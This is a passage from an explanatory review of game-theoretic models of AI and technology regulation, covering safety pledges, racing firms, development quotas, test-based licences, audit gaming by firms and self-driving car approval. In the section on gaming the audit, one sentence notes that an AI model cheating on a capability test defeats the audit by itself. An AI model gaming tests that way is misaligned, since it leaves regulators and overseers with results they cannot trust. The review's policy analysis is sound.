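*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model in which developers choose whether to expose themselves to sanctions. Two developers may pledge to work safely before they start, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If a developer pledges and then cuts corners, its rival or an outside institution punishes it. A developer that refuses to pledge can go as fast as it likes without being punished.

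A developer that refuses to pledge gains no advantage over its rival, because developers willing to pledge also go fast when the other side won't join them. With s at 1.5, two pledgers who keep their word earn 1 each, and any pair that includes a refuser earns 1.5(1 − p) each. Pledging therefore spreads at p = 0.6, where a pair with a refuser earns 0.6 each, and refusing spreads at p = 0.2, where such a pair earns 1.2 each. Ignoring the small cost of making a pledge, developers switch from refusing to pledging as p rises past 1/3, the same point at which safety becomes better for both.

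Sanctions for broken pledges can work even if the regulator doesn't know the risk. The regulator commits to them in advance, and the developers, who presumably know more about the danger, decide whether to pledge. The arrangement is therefore regulator-led in setting penalties and firm-led in deciding who is subject to them. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares it with no sanctions and with sanctions on everyone. Pledges greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without suppressing fast development in the innovation zone.

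Voluntary commitments can again leave the outside public unprotected. A developer can refuse to pledge because the harm would fall on other people, and then nobody is allowed to punish that developer. Pledges leave the decision to those who bear the risk only when developers bear most of it themselves.

### Catching a broken pledge

In these models, punishment starts in the round after a violation. A real developer that skips its promised tests will not announce it, and late detection can make the sanction useless.

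In a race of 100 steps, suppose an honest developer takes 1 step per round and a cheat takes 1.5, until an institution catches the cheat and slows it to 0.5. If the institution catches the cheat in round 30, the cheat has completed 45 steps and needs 110 more rounds, so the honest developer wins in round 100. If it catches the cheat in round 60, the cheat has completed 90 steps and wins in round 80. The institution therefore has to catch the cheat before round 50 for the honest developer to win. After that, only taking away the prize would work, and the regulator would be acting against the company that has just come to dominate the field.

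Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection, which must be higher when the shortcut is less dangerous to the developer. At p = 0.6, cheating against an honest rival earns 1.2 if nobody notices and nothing if the institution catches it early. Keeping the pledge earns 1, so a one-in-six chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. At p = 0.4, undetected cheating earns 1.8, so the chance must be at least 44%.

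Leaving enforcement to rivals creates two further problems. A developer can keep its own pledge but leave others to punish cheats. Han and colleagues also find that cheats survive when punishing them does the punisher a lot of harm. An outside institution removes both problems, though their model leaves out what the institution would spend on monitoring.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether journalists could detect unsafe developers. In its model, users decide whether to adopt an AI product using either their own judgement or a media outlet's advice. A good outlet costs something to follow and correctly identifies whether a developer is safe with probability q. If every user follows it, the developer sells to a share q of them when its product is safe and 1 − q when it isn't. Safety is therefore more profitable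 only if (2q − 1) times the income from selling to everyone exceeds the cost of safety. If safety costs 40% of that income, the outlet has to be right more than 70% of the time.

Users must also think the advice is worth paying for. When nearly every product is safe, following an outlet that sometimes makes mistakes is worse than trusting every developer, so users stop paying and developers have less reason to develop safely. The regulator in the inspection game had the same reason to stop inspecting. In the simulations by da Fonseca and colleagues, safe development collapsed when the information was too unreliable or when either safety or good media cost too much. Their examples include a Google search feature that suggested putting glue on pizza. Skipped tests on an unreleased model are much harder to detect than a public error like this.

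A developer may also be less willing to keep its pledge later in the race than at the start. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on their position in the race, what their opponents did and how the first round went. This evidence is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the race was short and stylised. But it gives a reason to doubt that developers follow one strategy throughout, as most developers in the evolutionary models do. Hidden progress may make restraint harder still, as Fudenberg and Koh found in work cited by *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

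Han and colleagues contrast AI with vaccines. A vaccine maker is rewarded only after showing the authorities that it followed the safety procedures, whereas an AI developer can usually release its product without doing so. Requiring approval before release would make monitoring easier, because the developer would have to produce the evidence and the regulator would not have to find it.

### When firms race at a loss

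In the evolutionary models, a developer chooses between safe and unsafe work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide their resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe.

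They find that splitting the same industry resources among more firms makes development faster and catastrophe more likely. They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

The following example has the same pattern, but its functions are simple ones invented for illustration. Each of N firms has resources R and spends a share z on speed. Its AGI arrives at a rate of zR, and if it arrives first, the chance of catastrophe is z. Without a catastrophe the winner gets V. With one, every firm loses D, whoever caused it. Firms discount the future at a rate of 1, so when all choose the same z, each expects

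U = zR × [V − z(V + ND)] / (1 + NzR).

A firm choosing its own z, given what the others do, stops adding speed when V − 2(V + D)z = U. At the critical size U is zero, so this condition gives z = V / (2V + 2D). The bracket in the payoff formula must also be zero, which gives z = V / (V + ND). The two are equal when

N = 2 + V/D.

If the prize and the loss are both 100, the critical number is three. The table divides a fixed pool of 10 units of resources among different numbers of firms.

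| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the risk of catastrophe) | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 42.0 |
| 2 | 22.1% | 11.6 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 27.3% | −9.4 |
| 10 | 29.1% | −16.4 |

With ten firms, each would be better off if AGI were impossible. But a firm that quits while the other nine continue as before has an expected payoff of −21, because it still suffers any catastrophe and gives up its chance of the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in a 2026 article by the Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It would explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology. The 2025 paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies related reasoning to states.

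### Fewer firms, fewer resources or binding promises

Consolidation reduces the risk in the example, but even a single firm accepts a 14.5% chance of catastrophe, because it weighs only its own gains and losses. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also shows that competing firms may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, which leaves too few of them in the market.

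Limiting resources such as computing power could make a two-firm race slower but riskier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk of catastrophe below the critical market size and raises it above that size. In the example, doubling every firm's resources cuts the risk from 22.1% to 21.4% with two firms and raises it from 29.1% to 29.9% with ten. With more resources, the outcome arrives sooner, so firms give it more weight today. A firm that expects to gain from the race then has more to protect and takes more care, while one that expects to lose has less reason to wait.

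A firm can also gain by binding itself to go slower. Suppose one of the two firms commits to spending 19% on speed instead of 22.1%. Its rival's best response is to drop to 21.4%, because a less dangerous race gives it more to lose by rushing. The firm that committed now expects 11.9 and its rival expects 14.3, up from 11.6 each. The rival gains far more, so each firm would rather the other went first. The promise has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do best by returning to about 22%.

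The last policy is a cautious public project. Suppose a government enters the example with half the industry's total resources and spends only a tenth of them on speed. With ten private firms, the overall risk falls from 29% to 26%, partly because the firms become very slightly more careful. With two, it falls from 22% to 21%, although the firms speed up because the new competitor makes their own places in the race less valuable. The benefit comes mostly from the chance that the careful project finishes first, so a government that pushed its project to win regardless of the risk would lose that benefit.

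### Why firms might ask for common rules

If the ten firms could set one level of spending on speed for all of them, they would do best at 3.8%. Each would then expect a gain of 1.6 instead of a loss of 16.4. No firm will limit itself to this level alone, and one that secretly exceeded it while the others complied would expect a gain of about 7. All ten therefore have a reason to ask for an enforced rule. In the Harris School of Public Policy article, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

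In a race, the rule helps because it holds back competitors, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model, a floor on two firms in the same supply chain helped because it let each rely on the other's work.

With the same payoffs, a firm could also have a less attractive motive for proposing a rule. If it went from being one of ten firms to one of two, its expected payoff would rise from −16.4 to 11.6, a bigger gain than it would get from the common speed limit. The largest firms might therefore prefer a rule so burdensome that it drives out smaller rivals to one that slows everybody. Either rule lowers the risk in the example, but only the speed limit restricts the firm that proposes it. A regulator judging such a request should look at how much the rule would change the proposer's conduct.

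### What changes as systems grow more capable

Greater capability could bring the prize closer, make it larger or make a disaster worse, and these have different effects.

| Change | Evolutionary race model | Illustrative speed-and-safety example |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is closer | Speed starts to matter more than monitoring or retaliation | Lowers the risk below the critical number of firms and raises it above |
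| The prize is larger | Same effect as a closer prize, and none once the prize already dominates | With ten firms, tripling V raises the risk from 29% to 40% |
| A disaster is worse | A higher p moves developers towards the compliance zone | With ten firms, tripling D cuts the risk to 15%, but each firm expects to lose 23 instead of 16 |

The effect of a closer prize is the most worrying for firm-led governance. In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. With b at 4, c at 1 and no outside monitoring, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so safety is better for both once p exceeds 0.5. Developers can also start out safe and then copy their rival's choice from the previous round. In Han and colleagues' model, this strategy beats unsafe development whenever p is above 0.25, so firms restrain one another without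 a regulator. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, they develop safely even though both would earn more from unsafe development.

That excess of caution seems to come from an oddity in the payoffs, which assign none of the disaster risk to a developer that keeps copying an unsafe rival. If it bore the same risk as the rival, the threshold would be 0.5 and the excess would disappear. The threat of retaliation would still keep developers acting safely above 0.5. But in a short race the threat adds nothing, because the unsafe developer takes the prize before losing a few rounds' income can hurt it. Arrangements among firms that worked while the prize was distant may therefore stop working as it gets close.

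The prospect of a worse disaster, by contrast, encourages restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models firms that can either race or keep pace with safety research, proves that firms must race when risk is low and they are impatient. Higher risk, faster progress on safety and greater patience all make restraint easier to sustain. But firms respond to the risk they perceive and the losses they bear. If an AI model becomes more dangerous mainly to people outside the industry, these payoffs give its developer no reason to be more careful.

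The prize and the possible damage will probably grow together. If both triple in the ten-firm example, the critical number stays at three and the risk stays at 29%, but each firm's expected loss triples to 49. The firms have a much stronger reason to want a common rule, but no more reason to slow down without one.

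## Private knowledge: limits on development and licences based on tests

Racing firms may all want a common limit, but the people who know most about the danger, and so about where to set the limit, work for the firms it would slow down. Asking them doesn't help much, since a developer that wants to continue will call its system safe whether or not it is. Economists and statisticians have studied two approaches to this problem. A regulator can cap development at a level that makes sense whatever the developer privately knows, or it can tie permission to test results, on terms that leave a developer with an unsafe system better off not applying.

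### A quota with no tax below it

*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, has much the same set-up as their adaptive cap model. In the earlier paper, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator begin with the same estimate of which it is. The developer privately learns more with each level of development. The level could be how widely the developer deploys the technology, or training compute, which some laws already use as a threshold. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid each level.

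An alternative is liability, which lets the developer go ahead but makes it pay if the technology proves harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that this reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the harm may appear long afterwards and a firm can't pay more than it has. Their regulator therefore acts in advance, and again looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whether warnings come early, late or never.

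That rule charges a fixed fee at the start, allows development up to a quota without further tax, and forbids anything beyond it. The proof begins with the case where the developer learns nothing, so the regulator knows as much as the developer. The regulator can then do no better than to stop development at the level with the highest combined payoff, by their shared estimate, and collect the developer's expected gain as a fee. No rule can guarantee more than this, since this case may be the true one.

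Without learning, the fee and the quota together deliver exactly this much, and learning can only improve on it. As with the adaptive cap, a developer that stops early has learned something that would make the regulator stop too. A developer that finds nothing discouraging continues to the quota, where the regulator planned to stop it anyway. A tax on each level would weaken the link between the developer's reasons for stopping and the regulator's, because the developer might stop to save tax when both sides would gain from another level.

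The fee is meant to raise revenue and does not improve safety. It equals the full gain the developer expects before learning anything, so a regulator that overestimates this gain will deter a worthwhile project. If the regulator knows only a range for the developer's payoffs, Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule sets the fee at the lowest gain in that range.

### A numerical path

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sides start with a 20% estimate that the technology is harmful. If it is beneficial, each level is worth 1 to the developer and 1 to the public. If it is harmful, the damage from successive levels is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for the developer, and 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on for the public.

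If nobody learns anything, the first level is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to each side. The second adds 0.4 for the developer and 0.2 for the public. The third adds nothing for the developer and lowers the public's payoff by 1. The best quota is therefore level 2. The fee is 1, the developer's whole expected gain, and the public expects 0.8 plus the fee.

Now suppose there is no quota or fee. No warnings come before level 3, and from then on half of the remaining harmful technologies reveal a fault at each new level. The developer stops when it finds a fault. The table gives the average gains expected at the start, so a project that has already stopped counts as zero.

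| Next level | Chance of harm if no warning has come | Developer's expected gain | Public's expected gain | Public's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 11% | 0 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| 5 | 6% | 0 | −3.25 | −5.35 |
| 6 | 3% | 0 | −5.3 | −10.6 |

From the third level onwards the developer just breaks even, and by assumption it carries on when indifferent. It is right to become more optimistic, because the chance of harm does fall. But the damage to the public triples with each level, while the chance of still having a harmful technology only halves. The public's expected loss reaches about 81 by level 10, and it grows without limit if the number of levels is unlimited.

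Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The developer is confident enough to continue, but a regulator with the same belief would stop. The developer needs odds of 32 to 1 that the technology is safe before it builds the sixth level, which is exactly what it has, while the public would need 243 to 1. This pattern is most plausible when the danger is a rare disaster, because each year without one is some evidence of safety, but not enough.

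With a tax of 0.5 per level, the developer would need more reassurance before each step, so harmful technologies would be found to be harmful more often, but the public's losses would still grow without limit. A tax of 1 or more would stop the developer from starting. A tax that rises steeply enough does protect the public, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax. Without a quota, how much the public loses depends on how differently the regulator and the developer view a disaster. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, where both are risk-averse, the loss is unlimited if the regulator is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer.

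Suppose that by level 2 the developer had good evidence that the chance of harm was only 1%. Both sides would then gain from going on to level 5, but the quota would forbid it. The regulator can't make an exception for confident developers, because one that was only slightly optimistic would claim the same confidence. Letting developers choose among several rules, in the hope that their choice reveals what they know, doesn't improve the guarantee either.

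### When the regulator learns too

The regulator can safely act on what it finds out for itself. Suppose that, at level 1, its own tests cut its estimate of harm from 20% to 8%, and it expects to learn nothing more. The best quota in the example then rises from 2 to 3. If the tests raise the estimate to 30%, development should stop at level 1. A regulator that expects to learn more at the next level may also allow development to continue for that reason, since it can still stop it afterwards.

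As with the adaptive cap, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from a quota that changes with the regulator's own belief, here combined with a fixed fee. This is a practical argument for giving regulators technical staff, because an agency that can't run tests has to keep the quota at 2, however safe the technology turns out to be.

A developer might avoid looking for bad news. This is less of a problem for the quota than for most rules, because the quota already allows for the worst case, in which the developer learns nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same rule remains best when the developer decides how much to spend on finding out and the regulator doesn't know what that costs.

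### What approval is worth

A regulator that bases licences on tests can be more generous to a developer with good evidence, if that evidence is hard to fake. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, start from drug approval. The regulator moves first by announcing the standard of proof. A company that privately knows whether its drug works then decides whether to pay C for a trial. Let p be the chance that a useless drug passes, and R the profit from approval. A company with a useless drug gains pR − C on average by applying, so it stays out only if pR is at most C.

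If a trial costs $50 million, p must be at most 5% when approval is worth $1 billion, 0.5% when it is worth $10 billion, and 0.05% when it is worth $100 billion. A fixed standard that is strict enough for ordinary products will therefore be too lenient for the most valuable ones.

Bates and colleagues apply the condition to three simplified versions of what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for. The table gives the expected profit from testing a placebo.

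| Standard for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Approval worth $10bn | Approval worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | $13m |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | $450m |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | $444m | $4.9bn |

The FDA uses far more judgement than this, and its usual practice is stricter than the loosest standard, though it approved the drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Bates and colleagues collect estimates of trial costs that range from $20 million to over $300 million.

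The condition changes how one should read an error rate. In another of their examples, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, nobody with a useless drug applies, so every approved drug works. If the trial stays the same but approval is worth $1 billion, everyone with a useless drug applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

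Stricter tests also reject more good products. If a trial with normally distributed results passes 5% of bad products and 80% of good ones, cutting the 5% to 0.5% lowers the share of good products that pass to about 46%. To get back to 80%, the applicant needs almost 90% more data. The extra data is usually worth paying for when approval is worth $10 billion, but requiring it favours applicants that can afford a large trial.

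Conversely, the test can be looser under this condition when approval is worth little. If R is only five times C, a company that knows its product is bad has no incentive to seek approval, even with a 20% chance of passing. The usual 5% standard would then reject more good products without deterring any more bad ones.

### Applicants who are unsure, reckless or persistent

That last piece of advice depends heavily on companies knowing whether their products are good. Suppose that approval is worth $10 billion, a trial costs $50 million, and the regulator has set p at the required 0.5%. A company that thinks its product has a 1% chance of being good, and knows that good products pass 80% of the time, will still apply. Even if bad products never passed, its expected gain would be 1% of 80% of $10 billion, or $80 million, which is more than the trial costs. If such companies judge their chances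 correctly, 38% of the products they get approved will be bad. So the condition deters companies that know their products are bad, but not companies that think theirs might be good, and the regulator needs ordinary statistical caution to deal with those.

A company's attitude to risk also affects whether it applies. Bates and colleagues show that, under the same condition, risk-averse companies with bad products stay out, although some with good products may stay out as well. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) includes these attitudes in its model of the approval game. Applicants that risk other people's money are harder to deter. If a start-up's founders pay a fifth of the cost of a $50 million trial and keep half of a $1 billion profit, a 5% chance of passing is worth $25 million to them, while their share of the trial costs $10 million.

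Cheap repeat attempts are a particular problem for software. Suppose the first application costs $50 million, but changing the system slightly and retesting it costs only $1 million. If a bad system has a 5% chance of passing each test, it needs 20 attempts on average, so the developer spends an average of $69 million to win approval worth $1 billion. For deterrence, C is therefore the cost of the next attempt. A regulator could limit the number of attempts or charge a large fee for each, but a large fee would also keep out good firms with small markets.

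The regulator also has to know R and p. The applicant knows R better than the regulator does, as with the private costs behind SpecGame's fines. Statisticians can calculate p for a drug trial because patients are assigned at random, but there is no equivalent way to calculate the chance that a dangerous AI model passes a safety test. To confirm by experiment that p is below 0.05%, a regulator would need to test about 6,000 models known to be dangerous and have none of them pass. For the most valuable AI systems, the condition therefore requires more precision than anyone can currently demonstrate.

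### Evidence that builds up over time

The licence described so far is all or nothing, but Bates and colleagues also allow the permitted profit to grow with the strength of the evidence. They measure evidence with an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. If the regulator caps profit at C times the e-value, a bad applicant can expect to get back no more than it paid. They prove that when the regulator doesn't know how many potential applicants are bad, a scheme has the best worst-case result if and only if bad applicants can't expect to profit from it. Otherwise, with enough bad applicants, the harm they do would outweigh any benefit from the good ones.

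An applicant that watches its results come in can also stop when they happen to look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the method to this case. For a bad product, their evidence score averages at most 1 no matter when the applicant chooses to stop, and the chance that it ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. The regulator can therefore set several milestone scores and attach a reward to each. A bad applicant can expect to collect at most the reward divided by the milestone score from each one, and the sum of these amounts must not exceed C.

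If C is $50 million, for example, the regulator could open a market worth $500 million once the evidence reaches 20, and a further $2.5 billion once it reaches 100. Each milestone uses $25 million of the allowance. This would suit a staged release, in which a developer sells first to a few customers and later to everyone. But the regulator can't take back a reward under this scheme, and the model includes no costs after the entry payment, so it fits best where most of the expense comes at the start.

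### Requirements that a licence can't enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, by Singh and colleagues, examines which requirements a licence of this kind can enforce. The regulator sees only a system's outputs. Each provider has an evidence distribution, the probability of each possible test result for its system, and the requirement classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to expect a loss and every compliant one to expect a profit. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve both if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex.

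"Convex" means that mixing non-compliant distributions never produces a compliant one. Suppose a medical system has to be right more than 75% of the time for men and for women. One model is right 95% of the time for men and 65% for women, and another is right 65% of the time for men and 95% for women. Both fail, but a provider that sends each question to one of them at random is right 80% of the time for both groups, so it complies without improving either model.

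The licence's average value to the mixed service is halfway between its average values to the two models. If neither model would recover the fee on average, the mixed service wouldn't either. So the regulator must either turn away a service that meets the requirement or offer terms under which licensing at least one failing model is profitable on average.

"Closed" means the non-compliant set includes its edge, so a system exactly on the limit must count as non-compliant. If it counted as compliant, the licence would have to reward it while giving nothing to almost identical systems that are non-compliant. When the set is closed and convex, the regulator can draw a straight boundary between it and any compliant provider, and build that provider's licence from the boundary.

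Checklists often violate the convexity condition because a system fails if it fails any one item. The non-compliant set is therefore the union of the sets that fail each item, which is usually not convex even if each of those sets is. A rule about the worst-served group has the same problem. A threshold on a single average avoids it, because mixing two systems whose averages fall below the threshold gives a system whose average does too.

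Both remedies that Singh and colleagues suggest have drawbacks. The first is for the regulator to treat every mixture of failing systems as failing too. In the medical example, this includes mixtures of systems that score 100% for one group and 75% for the other, so an honest provider would need an average above 87.5%, and a single model that scored 85% for everybody would be excluded. The second is to replace the two requirements with a required average, say above 82%. That excludes the mixture but admits a model that is right 98% of the time for men and 68% for women.

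The theorem may be less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It relies on the licence being worth the same for a mixture of models as for its component models on average. This holds if the licence depends on one result or adds up results one at a time. A regulator with two large samples could instead license only systems that score above 77% in both. Either failing model would rarely pass, while the mixture usually would. The regulator would then have enforced its requirement as written, but would have to decide whether to accept a provider meeting it by mixing two bad models.

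### The experiments on licences

Singh and colleagues first simulated a provider that mixed three prohibited distributions in equal parts. A regulator that tested the mixture against each of the three separately licensed it, because it differed from all of them, but a regulator that tested it against every possible mixture refused the licence. The simulation illustrates the theorem but provides little independent evidence for it.

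The second experiment used bird photographs. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a carelessly trained model learns to rely on the background. The non-compliant provider had such a model, while the compliant provider had trained its model to do well on the group of photographs it handled worst. The regulator prohibited every mixture of the careless model and random guessing. It used the first 300 samples for calibration. After that, the compliant provider's licence rose to the maximum value of 250, while the other provider could not recover its fee of 15. The difference came from hard cases such as waterbirds on land. The method worked well here, but the regulator had built its prohibited set from the careless model, and real regulators seldom have an example of the exact model they want to prohibit.

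In the third experiment, simulated providers bet on their own fairness, so the regulator didn't need to list the unfair distributions. The limit on the gap between two groups was 0.6. Compliant providers with a gap of 0.45 took part, but one with a gap of 0.5 might stay out because the statistic behind the licence tends to overstate the gap. The paper describes the 0.5 provider as non-compliant even though 0.5 is below the stated limit, so the exact cut-off is uncertain.

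None of these licences physically blocks anyone. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, they deter a bad provider only if it works out that it should expect to lose more than it gains by applying, and so doesn't apply.

### Gaming the audit

The licence models also assume honest tests. In the basic model of Bates and colleagues, the applicant can't do anything hidden that changes the result. If it can, the regulator's p is no longer the one that matters. Suppose that some trick raises a bad system's chance of passing from 0.5% to 20%. When approval is worth $10 billion, the developer would pay up to $1.95 billion for that trick, against $150 million when approval is worth $1 billion. Valuable approvals thus need stricter tests and also give developers more reason to defeat them. (A model that cheats in a capability test by itself causes the same trouble without any such decision by its developer.)

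Repeated audits give a firm more chances to do this. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a platform that reports a compliance figure between 0 and 1 over 12 rounds. The auditor checks some of the rounds and tolerates any error that chance could explain.

An auditor can catch a platform that overstates a true figure of about 0.5 by 0.05 if the report covers 1,000 cases, because the tolerance is then only 0.031. If the platform cuts the sample to 100, the tolerance grows to 0.098 and the same overstatement goes undetected, however often the auditor checks. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this tactic at the first audit, though it would also flag a platform that honestly had few cases. A platform that reported the most flattering of five defensible estimates each time raised its figure by 0.045 on average.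 An auditor who checked every third round took 2.7 rounds to detect this, or 4.2 with a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

Known audit dates helped the platform most. When it knew which rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and exaggerated in the rest, and no audit policy caught it. When the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them secret, a platform that always exaggerated was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. One that guessed the dates lasted 2.1 rounds. This fits the inspection game, in which the regulator gained by committing to an inspection rate, not by announcing which releases it would inspect. The simulated platforms follow fixed scripts and have no payoffs, so the results show which defences stop which tricks, but not how often real firms try those tricks.

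A regulator can't keep everything secret, because firms need to know what they have to achieve. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines what happens when the regulator publishes the measure itself. In the paper, a platform recommends posts, and a classifier scores each one for harm. Some posts exist in several versions that mean the same thing but get different scores, so the platform can show the version with the lowest score. In one example, the platform passes if its average score is at most 0.20, and one harmful post has a version that scores 0.10. The platform could show users only that version and still pass.

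The proposed fix gives each version the highest score that any equivalent version receives. In the same example, every harmful post then scores at least 0.85, so a platform that passes can devote at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of its recommendations to harmful posts. This limit holds whatever the platform chooses to show. However, somebody has to decide in advance which versions are equivalent, and the platform has an incentive to dispute each decision.

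## Automated driving: approval before sale or recall after it

Cars are safety-critical, so by Zhang and colleagues' criterion the regulator should lead, but not all governments have arranged it that way. In Europe, a maker must get approval before it sells a new model, which is close to a licence based on tests. In the United States, the maker itself certifies that the car meets federal standards and starts selling it, and the regulator steps in later if something goes wrong. Regulators under both systems now have to deal with self-driving cars.

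### Self-certification in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, writes minimum standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. Manufacturers must certify that their vehicles comply (NHTSA, 2020). The agency runs its own compliance tests, but no official has to examine a car before it goes on sale. If a defect appears later, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

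So the regulator writes the rules first, but the firm decides whether it has met them. Automated driving has no federal performance standards yet. NHTSA's 2026 announcement *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes work on the first ones, including a three-year, $5 million research consortium. Until they exist, a company can put a driverless car on the road without passing any federal test of how well it drives, though a state may require a permit.

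Existing standards block some driverless cars, but only because they assume a human driver. A car with no brake pedal fails to comply however well it drives, so its maker needs an exemption in advance. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has one that covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and NHTSA can adjust its oversight as the technology advances. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* also proposes dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will drive. The agency expects that makers may not need individual exemptions once it has updated all the old standards. If makers stop needing exemptions before the performance standards are ready, the US will lose its main federal check on these cars before sale.

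### Approval in Europe and Britain

Under type approval, an authority examines an example of a vehicle model and the maker's documents, and its approval covers every identical vehicle. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them. The EU has had a type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Many countries use the forum's rules in their own approval systems. One of the new regulations, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as Regulation 185, sets common terms for approving vehicles from light quadricycles to lorries and buses. The other is a "global technical regulation", which countries without type approval, such as the US, can also adopt.

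Makers have to present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. There is no single pass mark, so the approval authority has to judge the applicant's own argument, and unlike a drug trial, this assessment has no known error rate. The maker also needs a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the rules include monitoring after deployment.

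Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs type approval and then an authorisation to drive itself on public roads, and regulators keep powers over it once it is in use (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles until 9 September 2026, and CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A 2018 law let ministers list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

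### A game between a lawmaker, a car maker and drivers

Where nobody approves a car before sale, much depends on who pays after a crash. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models this liability as a leader-follower game with three levels.

1. The lawmaker sets a standard of care for human drivers and another for automated cars. Only the ratio of the two, k, affects the result. A k above 1 means that the law is stricter with humans.
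2. A single car maker chooses the care level of its whole fleet, c_A, by deciding how good its sensors will be.
3. Human drivers choose how carefully to drive. They can tell whether the other vehicle is automated, and they choose a care level, c_H, for meeting one.

After a crash between an automated car and a human driver, the human pays this share of the loss:

k × c_A / (k × c_A + c_H).

If the automated car's care is 1.2 and the human's is 0.4, the human pays 75% when k is 1 and 60% when k is 0.5.

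Each driver minimises the effort of driving carefully plus their expected share of crash losses. The maker minimises the cost of its sensors plus the crash losses it must pay, including the whole loss when two of its own cars collide. The lawmaker minimises everyone's effort and spending on care plus all crash losses, with 84% of the weight on the losses.

In the baseline simulation, the chance of a crash when two vehicles meet is 1/(1 + 10u), where u is their combined care, and the average damage is 20 − 5u. The burden of effort on a driver is 1/(1 − c/2) − 1. Sensors cost the maker [1/(1 − 0.4c) − 1]/√p per car, so they get cheaper as p, the automated share of traffic, grows. Drivers give effort and losses equal weight. The maker's weights are 0.125 for sensors, 0.25 for crashes between its own cars and 0.625 for crashes with humans. With k = 1, these equations give the following approximate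 values.

| Automated share of traffic | Care of automated cars | Human care when meeting one | Crash chance when the two meet | Crash chance over all meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | – | 7.6% |
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.47 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 1.23 | 0.42 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 1.19 | 0.43 | 5.8% | 4.4% |

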